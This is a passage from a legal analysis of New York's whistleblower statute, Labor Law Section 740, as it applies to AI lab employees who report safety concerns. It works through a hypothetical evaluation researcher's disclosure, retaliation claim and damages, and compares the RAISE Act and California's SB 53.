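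A contract that required the researcher to tell the company about contact with regulators would also go beyond Section 740's notice rule, which does not require her to disclose that she has filed a complaint. Such a contract would make the portal's anonymous option useless to her.

### What company policies now allow

OpenAI's current policy is much more permissive than the agreements the employees described. In the version adopted on January 12, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company in advance, and promises not to retaliate against good-faith reports. The outside authorities include state agencies that enforce any law, which covers New York's Attorney General.

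OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy could mislead an employee in New York. If she follows the policy and goes straight to the Attorney General, she has complied with OpenAI's rules but not with Section 740's notice rule, unless an exception applies. To hold OpenAI to its promise, she would have to show that the policy is legally binding. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights unless they say so, and that employment contracts often disclaim them. Section 740 preserves an employee's existing contract rights but does not make a policy a contract.

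OpenAI is less clear about documents. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) stated that the company did not prohibit anyone from providing "documents or other information" to the authorities it listed. The 2026 version omits that phrase from its section on outside reports, and another section lists taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law". An employee therefore has to know what the law protects before she can tell whether she is breaking the policy. In its announcement of the new version, OpenAI (2026) cited national security as a reason to keep prohibiting the disclosure of trade secrets, again with an exception for protected disclosures.

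Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy, as AIWI (2025) points out. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. An employee who reports a breach of the framework may therefore be reporting a violation of law without being covered by the published policy.

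In a November 2025 survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, xAI answered that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies, according to AIWI. Job applicants therefore cannot compare these policies, although employees can read their own company's at work.

### The federal immunity for trade secrets

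A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An AI company's unpublished results and the prompts it uses to test for dangerous knowledge could both qualify. Congress created an immunity for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, codified at Section 1833(b) of Title 18 in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018).

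The immunity applies only if the employee discloses the secret "in confidence". A complaint through the Attorney General's portal should meet this condition, while a post on social media would not. The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official, although the employee may reach the official indirectly. An outside safety organization does not qualify, even if it works closely with the developer. A journalist does not qualify either, and a foreign regulator probably does not.

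The employee must also make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". If the researcher sends the log to the Attorney General and also threatens to release it unless the company improves her severance package, the company will argue that reporting was not her only purpose. The violation need only be suspected, and Section 1833(b) does not expressly require reasonable grounds for the suspicion. Still, an employee who could not explain her suspicion would have trouble showing that she was reporting a suspected violation.

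Section 740 can protect an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous practice, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation, so it may not cover a report of danger alone. Suppose a tester discovers that a model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, and the company follows its framework and describes the result honestly. Section 740 might protect the tester from dismissal, but he could still be liable for revealing the secret prompts that produced the result. He could describe the danger without the prompts. If the company had called the model safe in its transparency report, he could also report the suspected false statement, and the immunity would be available.

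Even when the employee meets all these conditions, the immunity covers only liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". A claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement rests on contract law, so the employee would also need the public-policy argument. The section also does not excuse illegal acts such as accessing files without authorization, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* explains.

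Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in any contract that governs confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal trade-secret statute. The omission does not cancel the contract, so a missing notice does not mean the employee may ignore the other terms.

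An employee may have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's trade-secret claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. The judge treated the immunity as a defense that depended on facts the court did not yet have, such as whether the employee had used the documents for anything else.

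### Employees who copy documents

AI developers have good security reasons to control their files. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. A biological evaluation may contain instructions that the developer is trying to keep from the public. A copy on a personal laptop is easier to steal than one on a company server. Anthropic protects its models by checking each user's permission and by using two-party controls, which require a second person's involvement for access. An employee who bypassed one of these controls to support a complaint would create the kind of risk that the RAISE Act is meant to reduce.

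Federal courts have tried to balance these interests when employees copy documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an appeals court listed six factors to weigh in a discrimination case, including how the employee obtained the documents, who received them, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company rules. The employee lost, partly because the files she sent to her lawyers did not concern the pay discrimination she was suing over.

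In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data while preparing a fraud claim on behalf of the government. The federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld a ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement, and the volume of data counted heavily in its decision. The court left open whether public policy might excuse some copying, but said that an employee would have to show why the documents were reasonably necessary to the claim. *Cafasso* doesn't bind New York's courts or concern Section 740, though a judge with an AI case would probably ask similar questions.

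Criminal law is less of a threat to an employee who opens files she already has permission to see. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using accessible information for a forbidden purpose. The researcher would face more risk if she borrowed a colleague's password. New York also has an offense called unlawful use of secret scientific material. In *People v. Aleynikov* (2018), the Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer who copied the bank's trading code to an outside server before joining a start-up. The offense requires an intent to appropriate the use of the material, which is harder to prove against someone who sends a test log to the Attorney General than against someone leaving for a competitor.

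The more likely consequence is dismissal. An employer can cite a broken rule on documents to argue that it fired the employee for reasons other than the protected report. The employee could respond that the company ignored similar conduct by others, or that handing over the document was part of the protected disclosure. The second argument is weaker for an employee who copied files but never gave them to anyone.

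A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate the two grounds. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak said that the company gave him only one reason, the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluation organization, and that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni understood OpenAI to be accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' open letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute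 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not publish the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. METR is not a public body under Section 740, and sharing information with it would not by itself have been a protected disclosure. Safety complaints to a supervisor could have been protected if they concerned a suspected violation or a specific danger. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers because of those complaints or because of the information that left the company.

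### Privileged and classified material

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. Emailing the existing test log to the legal department therefore does not make the log privileged, but an email asking the company's lawyers whether the log reveals a violation probably is privileged. The privilege belongs to the company, and Section 740 does not give an employee power to waive it. The researcher can tell the Attorney General which version the company tested without repeating what its lawyers said about it.

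Her internal complaint may be harder to use than she expects if the legal department handles it, because the company could claim privilege. AIWI criticizes OpenAI's policy for not ruling out such a claim over discussions about reports and investigations. The March 1 message to her manager avoids most of this problem because she wrote it to report a false passage, not to ask for legal advice.

Being a public body under Section 740 does not give a state prosecutor clearance to read classified information, and a state employment statute cannot authorize a disclosure that federal secrecy law forbids. The trade-secret immunity does not help either, since it covers only liability under trade-secret law. An employee on a classified project would need to report classified material through a federal channel, such as an inspector general with the right clearance. She could still report an unclassified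 fact, like a false statement on the company's website, if she could explain it without classified details.

### What the researcher could hand over

Suppose the log is in a shared evaluation folder that the researcher uses for her work. The log's first page gives the test date and the identifier of the earlier model version. The rest contains prompts about pathogens and the model's answers. The folder holds 4,000 other files, including colleagues' notes and a few emails with the company's lawyers.

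If she describes the log from memory, she avoids every dispute about copying. The description may still reveal confidential information, but she is disclosing only what she needs to explain the suspected violation. However, she might misremember the version identifier, and investigators would have no document to check it against.

She can reduce that problem by identifying the log in her complaint by its file name, its folder, the date of the test and the names of the people who ran it. Investigators could then demand that log from the company instead of asking for all its safety records. A company that reasonably anticipates an investigation may also have to preserve relevant documents, according to Mondaq. Identifying the log this way is probably her best option, since nothing in her manager's March 12 reply suggests that anyone plans to delete it.

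Attaching the log gives investigators stronger evidence immediately, but the portal's upload function does not give an employee the right to take a file. The federal immunity should cover disclosing the log confidentially to report the suspected violation. The employer might still sue for breach of contract or dismiss the employee for breaking company rules.

She could lower the risk by asking a lawyer first, since the immunity also covers disclosures to a lawyer. The first page alone might be enough to show that the company tested the wrong version, and sending only that page would keep the dangerous biological material out of the complaint. If she does this, she should tell investigators that the other pages exist, so that nobody can accuse her of hiding context.

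Copying the entire folder would be much harder to defend. Most of its 4,000 files have nothing to do with the false passage, some are privileged, and others could help someone make a weapon. The company could compare her to Cafasso and argue that she took everything available and looked for a justification later. Keeping the folder at home would add to the difficulty, because the immunity covers disclosure to an official or attorney and does not mention private storage.

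If she had evidence that someone was deleting the test records, copying the log could be the only way to preserve it. The same evidence might let her go to the Attorney General without first notifying her supervisor. It would still justify copying only files that are both at risk and relevant to the violation.

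## Suing over retaliation

On Thursday, April 15, 2027, the developer dismisses the evaluation researcher. A vice president tells her that the company is reorganizing its model testing and no longer needs her. The dismissal comes 45 days after she told her manager about the false passage and 24 days after she complained to the Attorney General.

In *Callahan v. HSBC Holdings plc*, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2024) listed three elements of a Section 740 claim: a protected act, a retaliatory action and "some causal connection" between them. Most rulings on these elements since 2022 come from an early stage of the case, so they show what an employee has to allege but not what would persuade a jury. Some claims fail at this stage. In March 2025, a Brooklyn judge dismissed the claim of a pharmacist who alleged that his workload had grown too heavy after a colleague resigned, according to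 Carter Ledyard (2025), the law firm that represented the pharmacy.

### The protected act and the employer's knowledge

The researcher should rely on both her March 1 message and her March 22 complaint, in case a court decides that she gave the company too little time to correct the report before she filed the complaint.

The employer must also have known about the protected act. Knowledge is an element of a retaliation claim under New York's state and city human rights laws, which courts draw on when they interpret Section 740. Pospis Law's *Retaliation Claims Sufficiently Alleged; Termination Occurred Day After HR Contact* (2024) excerpts a decision that lists knowledge alongside the protected activity, the employer's response and the causal link.

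The manager answered the researcher's message, but the vice president may testify that she did not know anyone had complained when she chose whom to dismiss. The researcher would then need evidence that the manager told the vice president about the complaint or influenced her choice, for example by putting the researcher's name on the list.

### What counts as retaliatory action at an AI lab

Section 740 forbids an employer to "discharge, threaten, penalize, or in any other manner discriminate against" a worker for using rights under the statute. The statute names dismissal, suspension and demotion, but does not limit retaliation to those actions.

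*Callahan* shows how broadly the general words can apply. Stephen Callahan, a trader at HSBC, told managers several times that colleagues were front-running, or trading for the bank on advance knowledge of customers' orders. He alleged that the bank then denied him a promised promotion, suspended him with pay, withheld his bonus, fired him and filed a negative report with the securities industry's regulator about his departure. Oetken let the Section 740 claim continue over all five actions. For the bonus, he used a test from federal discrimination law, which asks whether an action might have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. The human rights laws have a similar test.

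Removing an evaluator from a project could meet this standard even if their salary stays the same. A researcher moved from testing unreleased models to updating old documentation loses much of what makes the job valuable, including results to show a future employer. A transfer between two comparable evaluation teams would be harder to call a penalty.

Loss of system access resembles the trader's paid suspension. HSBC said it had suspended him because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had asked about five of his trading sequences. He alleged that such requests were routine and that the bank did not normally suspend traders while it answered them. Oetken distinguished reasonably enforcing an existing disciplinary policy from taking an action that goes beyond what employees normally face. An AI developer that revokes access in every suspected leak could therefore defend doing so after an employee's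 report. Its defense would be weaker if it normally let people keep working during an investigation but made an exception for someone who had complained about safety.

Canceling equity that an employee has already earned is clearly a penalty. Denying an employee a new stock grant that colleagues receive is closer to the withheld bonus in *Callahan*. Whether the employee can recover the equity's value is a separate, harder question.

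The statutory language relevant to bad references covers actions or threats that would harm a former employee's "current or future employment". The nearest decisions conflict. They concern Form U5, on which a securities firm must state why an employee left. Oetken let a claim over the form continue because the filing was so closely linked to the dismissal. In *Ramos v Deutsche Bank Sec., Inc*, Goetz (2026) relied on the same link but reached the opposite result, reasoning that the form merely followed from the dismissal and should not have been a separate claim. He also dismissed a defamation claim over the form, because the Court of Appeals has given employers absolute immunity from such claims.

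AI companies have no equivalent of Form U5, so if the researcher's former manager tells another lab that she leaks secrets, no regulator required it. That makes the reference easier to treat as a separate retaliatory action. The main obstacle is evidence, since the other lab may never tell her what it heard.

The statute expressly forbids employers from threatening to report the suspected immigration status of a worker, or of a worker's family or household member, to a government agency. Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If one of them plans to write to the Attorney General and a manager says to "think about your visa" first, the manager has probably made an unlawful threat, even without mentioning the immigration authorities, because the general ban on retaliation also covers threats. A routine notice to the government that a sponsored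 worker's job has ended is different if the law requires it, though the worker could still challenge the dismissal that led to it.

### Proving the causal link

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, but some make openly hostile remarks. In May 2026, a federal court in New York refused to dismiss a claim by an executive at Chartwell Pharmaceuticals who said he lost his job for reporting unsafe manufacturing. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the court found direct evidence of hostility in the allegation that someone had told him to "mind his own business".

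Without such a remark, employees usually start with how soon the employer acted after their report. In *Ramos*, Goetz quoted a federal appeals ruling that even a gap of two or three months can be too long if nothing else suggests retaliation. In *Irrera v Bernstein Equity Partners, LLC*, the Manhattan trial judge Judy Kim (2025) cited a state appellate decision that a five-month gap was not enough by itself to show retaliation. The researcher's gap of 45 days is shorter than any of these.

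A longer gap does not defeat a claim if other facts point to retaliation. Edoardo Irrera, the plaintiff in Kim's case, was a managing director at a private equity firm. In December 2021, he objected that the firm was giving potential business partners false information about its size. The firm dismissed him eight months later, which Kim considered too long a gap to prove anything on its own. But Irrera also alleged that within days of his objection the owner had asked him to resign because he was not a good "cultural fit", and had then ignored his messages and asked him to postpone a business trip. The firm had allegedly prevented him from doing his job and then fired him for not doing it. Kim found that these allegations supported an inference of retaliation.

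In *Señal v. Lynch* (2023), the New York Appellate Division accepted a gap of almost three years between an employee's report and his dismissal. Esperidion Señal had worked at a priests' residence for 18 years when he reported his belief that a supervisor had deliberately given a retired priest a fatal overdose of morphine. His employer then put him on leave throughout an investigation and dismissed him when it ended. An AI company that spends a year investigating the conduct of an employee who reported a concern may therefore gain little from the delay.

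Ramos, a senior operations manager at Deutsche Bank, reported problems in the bank's lending business in November and December 2023 and lost his job on March 27, 2024. The bank said he had made an anti-Asian remark about a gift in Hello Kitty wrapping paper. He alleged that executives began building this pretext in January, a month after his complaints. Goetz measured the time from his complaints to the start of the alleged scheme, not to the dismissal, and let the claim over the dismissal continue. If the Manhattan researcher obtains emails showing that the reorganization first came up on March 3, two days after her message, she could make the same argument.

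Courts have not settled how large a part the report must have played in the firing. Under a "but-for" test, the researcher must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not reported. Under a "contributing factor" test, she need only prove that the report was one of the reasons she lost it. The difference matters if the company had really planned to cut a third of its evaluators and she had ranked last on the team since January. She might then have lost her job anyway, and so fail the but-for test, even if her manager's anger about the report contributed to the decision.

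Callahan also sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects employees who report securities fraud and uses the contributing-factor test. Oetken said that HSBC's argument about the exchange's letter would have been more persuasive under a but-for test. He then let the Section 740 claim continue for largely the same reasons, without deciding which test a jury should apply.

In Kim, the court held that courts should analyze causation under Section 740 as they do under the state and city human rights laws. An employee could cite this to argue for the easier test in New York City's law, which requires only that retaliation was part of the motive. The employer would point to "because" in Section 740, a word the US Supreme Court has read as a but-for test in federal retaliation law.

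### The employer's explanation

Section 740 makes it "a defense" that the employer acted on grounds other than the employee's use of protected rights, which suggests that the employer has to prove those grounds. In discrimination cases, however, courts usually require the employer only to offer a legitimate reason with some evidence, and the employee then has to show that the reason is false or incomplete. If courts use this method in Section 740 cases along with the causation analysis, the employee will bear the final burden of proof. Section 740 has no counterpart to California's rule, which expressly shifts a heavy burden of proof to the employer.

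Both sides will argue about whether the reorganization was real. Oetken listed evidence that can expose a pretext, including shifting explanations, false explanations, uneven use of company policies and a change in attitude toward the employee after the report. The researcher would want to know whether anyone else on her team lost a job, whether the company advertised a similar position afterward, and how her manager rated her work before March 1. It helps her if the company first cites the reorganization and later says her work was poor.

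The defense is stronger when the company can point to a specific rule the employee broke. According to a decision on the New York Courts website, the hospital said it dismissed McCormick, the respiratory therapist, because she had violated hospital policy on May 21, 2015. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a security violation, such as copying an entire evaluation folder to a personal laptop.

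A company can also argue that an event between the report and the dismissal broke the connection between them. HSBC made this argument about the exchange's letter. Oetken accepted that the letter might be an intervening event, but found that it did not remove every inference of retaliation, because Callahan alleged that the bank had treated other traders under similar scrutiny differently.

### Whom to sue, where and by when

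The researcher has two years from the retaliatory action to sue, so she must file suit over her dismissal by April 15, 2029. That day is a Sunday, and she would be unwise to rely on an extension to Monday. The statute does not pause the deadline during severance negotiations, an internal appeal or an investigation by the Attorney General.

Each retaliatory action probably has its own deadline. If the company removed her from her project on March 25, 2027, she has until March 25, 2029, to sue over the removal, although she could use it as evidence of the company's motive after that date. If the company gave her a bad reference in June 2028, she would have until June 2030 to sue over it, but the reference would not revive an expired claim over her dismissal. She should count the time to sue over the dismissal from the day the company told her about it, even if she stayed on the payroll for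 another month.

Other statutes can have much shorter deadlines. Callahan lost three of his five federal claims because he missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley for filing a complaint with the Labor Department, though the same events remained part of his Section 740 case. If the researcher also had a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, her 180 days would end on October 12, 2027.

If the researcher lives in Brooklyn, she can sue there or in Manhattan, where the company dismissed her. If the company's headquarters is in San Francisco, she has no third county in New York to choose from. Callahan went to federal court, which can hear a state-law claim if the two sides are citizens of different states and the amount in dispute is large enough. A California developer might move the researcher's case to federal court on the same basis.

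The employee will probably have to sue the company rather than her manager. In *Señal*, the Appellate Division dismissed the claim against the supervisor personally because the plaintiff had not shown that the supervisor had an employer's powers, such as the power to fire him. Kim let Irrera sue the private equity firm's owner, who allegedly directed his work and dismissed him. An AI start-up's founder might be in a similar position to that owner, but a team leader in a company with thousands of employees usually would not be.

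### The jury and arbitration

In October 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan held that the right to a jury trial under Section 740 covers a former Mount Sinai Hospital employee's claim for future lost wages, as well as the question of whether the employer retaliated, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Jury to Weigh Ex-Mount Sinai Employee’s Front-Pay Claims* (2025) reports. The judge said no court had addressed the question of future wages since the 2021 amendment. A jury might be more generous than a judge toward an employee who lost her job for telling the truth, but it might also have less sympathy for one who earned half a million dollars a year.

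An employee can lose this right through an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker chosen under the contract. Commercial Division Blog (2024) describes a case in which a company's former president alleged that his dismissal violated Section 740. His employment agreement required arbitration of any claim "arising out of or relating" to it. The court sent the case to arbitration, although the clause did not mention whistleblowers or Section 740. The company had also argued that an arbitrator should decide whether the clause covered the claim, according to the decision published by the New York State Unified Court System.

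New York judges have little discretion to refuse arbitration if the arbitration agreement is valid. In a May 2026 discrimination case, a court explained that state procedure then directs it to compel arbitration, according to Pospis Law's *Employment Discrimination Claims Subject to Arbitration, Court Rules* (2026). The agreement must be "clear, explicit and unequivocal", so an employee can object that she never accepted the clause. The Federal Arbitration Act also applies to contracts that involve interstate commerce. Pospis Law's *Court Grants Defendant’s Motion to Compel Arbitration of Gender/Pregnancy Discrimination Claims* (2025) excerpts a ruling that interprets this condition broadly, and a job at a company that sells AI services nationwide would almost certainly meet it.

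The researcher could argue that the statute's right to a jury trial should prevail over a standard contract term. The ruling against the company president makes that argument difficult, and the federal act generally overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements. Congress has made an exception for sexual harassment and sexual assault cases, but a dispute about a transparency report does not qualify. *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal judge in New York sent a former Meta employee's retaliation suit to arbitration because her complaints about the treatment of women did not involve alleged sexual harassment. Meta also develops AI, so its safety staff may have signed similar agreements.

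An arbitrator can normally award the remedies that the statute provides, so arbitration does not necessarily reduce what the researcher can recover. But arbitration is usually private, and awards are hard to appeal. If AI companies send most of these disputes to arbitration, courts will have few chances to decide how Section 740 applies to AI safety reports. The researcher's arbitration agreement with the developer would not stop the Attorney General, who did not sign it, from suing the developer over the false report.

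### What a court can award

A court "may" order any combination of the remedies in Section 740, so an employee who wins may not get all of them. The court can issue an injunction against continued retaliation, which would help if the company kept telling other labs that the researcher was a security risk.

Reinstatement would return her to the same or an equivalent job, with full benefits and seniority. That could be awkward in a small evaluation team, where she would need access to unreleased models and the trust of people she had accused. The company may also have dissolved the team by the time of the trial. Front pay would then cover the wages she loses after the judgment. For the period before the judgment, she can recover "lost wages, benefits and other remuneration". Courts normally subtract what a dismissed employee earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. If the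 researcher turned down an equally good job two months after her dismissal, the company would argue that her losses ended then, at about $83,000.

The employer may also have to pay the employee's reasonable legal costs. This matters for employees with modest losses, since a lawyer may otherwise cost more than the case is worth. The statute does not list damages for emotional distress, so an employee who wants them needs another legal basis, such as the claim Ramos brought for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

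The civil penalty cannot exceed $10,000, about one week of the researcher's total pay. A penalty that size would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The statute does not specify who receives the penalty or whether a court can impose it more than once for several retaliatory actions.

Punitive damages could matter more, because the statute sets no maximum. The violation must be "willful, malicious or wanton", so the employee does not have to prove malice. Section 740 does not define "willful", but an email from an executive saying "get rid of her before she talks to the state again" would be strong evidence of a willful violation. A company would have a better defense if it dismissed someone after its lawyers sincerely but wrongly concluded that Section 740 did not apply. Without decisions on comparable facts, nobody can reliably predict the amount.

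### Whether unvested equity counts

Equity typically vests over several years, and the researcher loses $200,000 a year that would have vested if she had stayed. No court appears to have decided whether Section 740 covers such a loss.

The text favors her because the legislature added "other remuneration" to wages and benefits, and stock given in exchange for work fits the ordinary meaning of that phrase. A reinstated employee also regains "seniority rights", which arguably include the time that counts toward vesting. The company would reply that its stock plan cancels unvested shares on the day an employee leaves, so she never had a right to them. But she would have stayed and earned them if the company had not retaliated, and allowing it to rely on the dismissal would let it profit from its own violation.

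The value of the shares may be harder to prove. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, and the company may restrict when staff can sell them. She could use the price of a recent sale to employees or investors, while the company would argue that the shares might later have fallen in value. A court that accepted her claim in principle could still reject part of the amount as speculative.

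She may also have a contract claim, which Section 740 preserves. Irrera's employment agreement promised a $250,000 "equity buy-out" in two installments, and the firm did not pay the second after dismissing him. The agreement described his annual bonus as discretionary but not the buy-out, and it did not say that the buy-out depended on his staying. Kim let him sue for the unpaid $125,000. The buy-out was a cash payment, not unvested stock, so the ruling helps the researcher only if her own documents also don't say that her stock depends on her staying. Most stock plans state what happens when someone leaves.

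A promise in a handbook is less reliable. In *Señal*, the Appellate Division dismissed a contract claim based on an employee handbook because the handbook disclaimed any contractual rights.

### The researcher's losses

Suppose the researcher is out of work for ten months and starts a new job on February 15, 2028. The new employer pays her a $250,000 salary and $100,000 a year in equity, which is $150,000 a year less than before. After two years there, her pay catches up. Her losses depend mainly on whether the court counts equity:

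| Period | Salary and equity | Salary only |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months without work | $416,667 | $250,000 |
| Two years in the new job | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $716,667 | $350,000 |

The equity is therefore worth about $367,000 to her case, more than all her lost salary. The salary-only figure also assumes that the court ignores equity in both jobs. If the court counted only the new job's equity, that job would appear to pay $50,000 a year more than her old salary. Her losses would then end the day she started it and total at most $250,000. She should insist that the court treat both employers' equity the same way.

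The date of the judgment determines how much of the total is front pay. If she wins on February 15, 2029, she will already have lost about $567,000 and will lose another $150,000 over the following year. The $150,000 is a prediction, and the company could argue that she will get a raise or a better job sooner.

These figures exclude legal costs, interest and punitive damages. The maximum civil penalty would raise the larger total to about $727,000. Many cases end in a settlement, and she would probably accept less in one to avoid years of litigation and the risk of losing.

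### When the employee pays the employer's costs

A court may order an employee to pay the employer's reasonable legal fees and costs if her lawsuit was "without basis in law or in fact". If the employer is a large AI developer with an expensive law firm, that could be more than she earns in a year. But the court can't make her pay just because she lost, and it can decline to even if her claim had no basis.

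The researcher has little reason to fear this. She has a written complaint and a written refusal, and she was dismissed within seven weeks of her first message. If a jury believes that the company was genuinely reorganizing, she will lose, but her case will still have been reasonable. An employee would be at greater risk if he had invented a report after learning of his dismissal, or if the documents showed that the company had decided to fire him before he raised any concern. Someone who went straight to the Attorney General without notifying a supervisor falls in between. He would probably lose, but an honest argument that one of the five exceptions applied should give his claim some basis in law.

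## How AI-specific whistleblower laws compare

Section 740 is a general statute that applies equally to hotels, hospitals and banks. Lawmakers have also written whistleblower rules specifically for people who work on AI. California has enacted some, Congress is considering others, and New York's RAISE Act contained a section on employees when it was introduced.

### The clause New York dropped

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the RAISE Act, S. 6953, on March 27, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers and their contractors from preventing or punishing an employee's disclosure to the developer or the Attorney General if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100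 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through an AI model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The clause would not have required employees to notify a supervisor first. It would also have applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", and its wording suited warnings about improbable catastrophes better than Section 740 does. An employee who reports a lawful practice under Section 740 has to point to a "specific" danger, whereas the clause required only that the risk be unreasonable, and a small chance of killing thousands of people may well be unreasonable.

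The definition of an employee included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on the risk of critical harm. The clause also bound a developer's contractors, so an outside testing firm could not have fired a tester for reporting such a risk at the developer. Section 740 may leave that tester unprotected, since it covers reports about the worker's own employer.

The clause might still have been useless to the Manhattan researcher, who has no evidence that the model is dangerous. The bill banned knowingly false statements in the documents it required, but the clause protected only reports of risk. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, but the clause offered little money. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. A dismissed employee would have needed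 Section 740 to recover lost wages, which the clause did not mention.

### When and why lawmakers removed it

In one of two June 2025 revisions, lawmakers removed the section of the RAISE Act that protected employees who make reports, about six months before Governor Hochul signed the bill in December. The version that the New York State Senate printed on June 9, S. 6953-B, has no such protection, and its section 1422 concerns violations. The Assembly's matching text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also lacks the protection. The legislative tracker Plural Policy records an earlier revision on June 3 and passage by both chambers on June 12. Cooley, however, says that the signed law still contained the section and that the March 2026 amendment removed it. Cooley also attributes to the signed law an annual outside audit that appears in the March 2025 text but not in the June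 9 version, so it probably described the bill as introduced.

Removing the whistleblower section reversed one of the bill's stated aims. In a memo, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, had listed "Not fire employees that flag risks" among four things that AI labs needed to do, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes Bores explaining, after the June revisions, that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section. His explanation does not name Section 740 but almost certainly refers to it.

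The explanation was more convincing in June 2025 than it is now. The bill that passed that month prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who reasonably believed that a release created such a risk could have reported it under Section 740 as a violation of law, without showing a substantial and specific danger. Hochul's amendment removed that prohibition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An employee who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous can now rely only on Section 740's "substantial and specific danger" ground, which is harder to satisfy.

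Even in June 2025, Section 740 did not replace everything in the clause. It required most employees to approach a supervisor first, and it did not clearly cover testers at outside firms. Lawmakers had another chance to address this in negotiations with Hochul, who opened with a proposal that matched California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). SB 53 has whistleblower provisions, but the final RAISE Act does not, which the law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists among the most notable differences between the two laws.

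### What SB 53 gives California employees

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The incidents listed in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* closely resemble those in the RAISE Act. Someone who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge is a covered employee. A recruiter or an engineer who makes the model faster probably is not, even if they discover the same false statement. One could argue either way about someone who helps with safety tests for two weeks before each launch.

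The text on FindLaw requires reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Section 740's danger test uses nearly the same words but doesn't require a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the RAISE Act does. A report that a chatbot encourages individual teenagers to harm themselves might therefore meet Section 740's danger test but not SB 53's.

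Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee does not have to report internally first. "The Attorney General" presumably means California's, so a complaint to New York's Attorney General may fall outside the law.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Section 740 does not mention such contracts, so a researcher in Manhattan would have to challenge one using the section's ban on penalizing employees and the general rule that courts do not enforce contracts that violate public policy.

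Large frontier developers must also give employees an internal channel for anonymously reporting information that they believe in good faith indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must send summaries of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. An executive who ignores a warning therefore cannot easily keep it from the board. The monthly updates also give employees evidence of what the company knew and when, which could help them in a later lawsuit.

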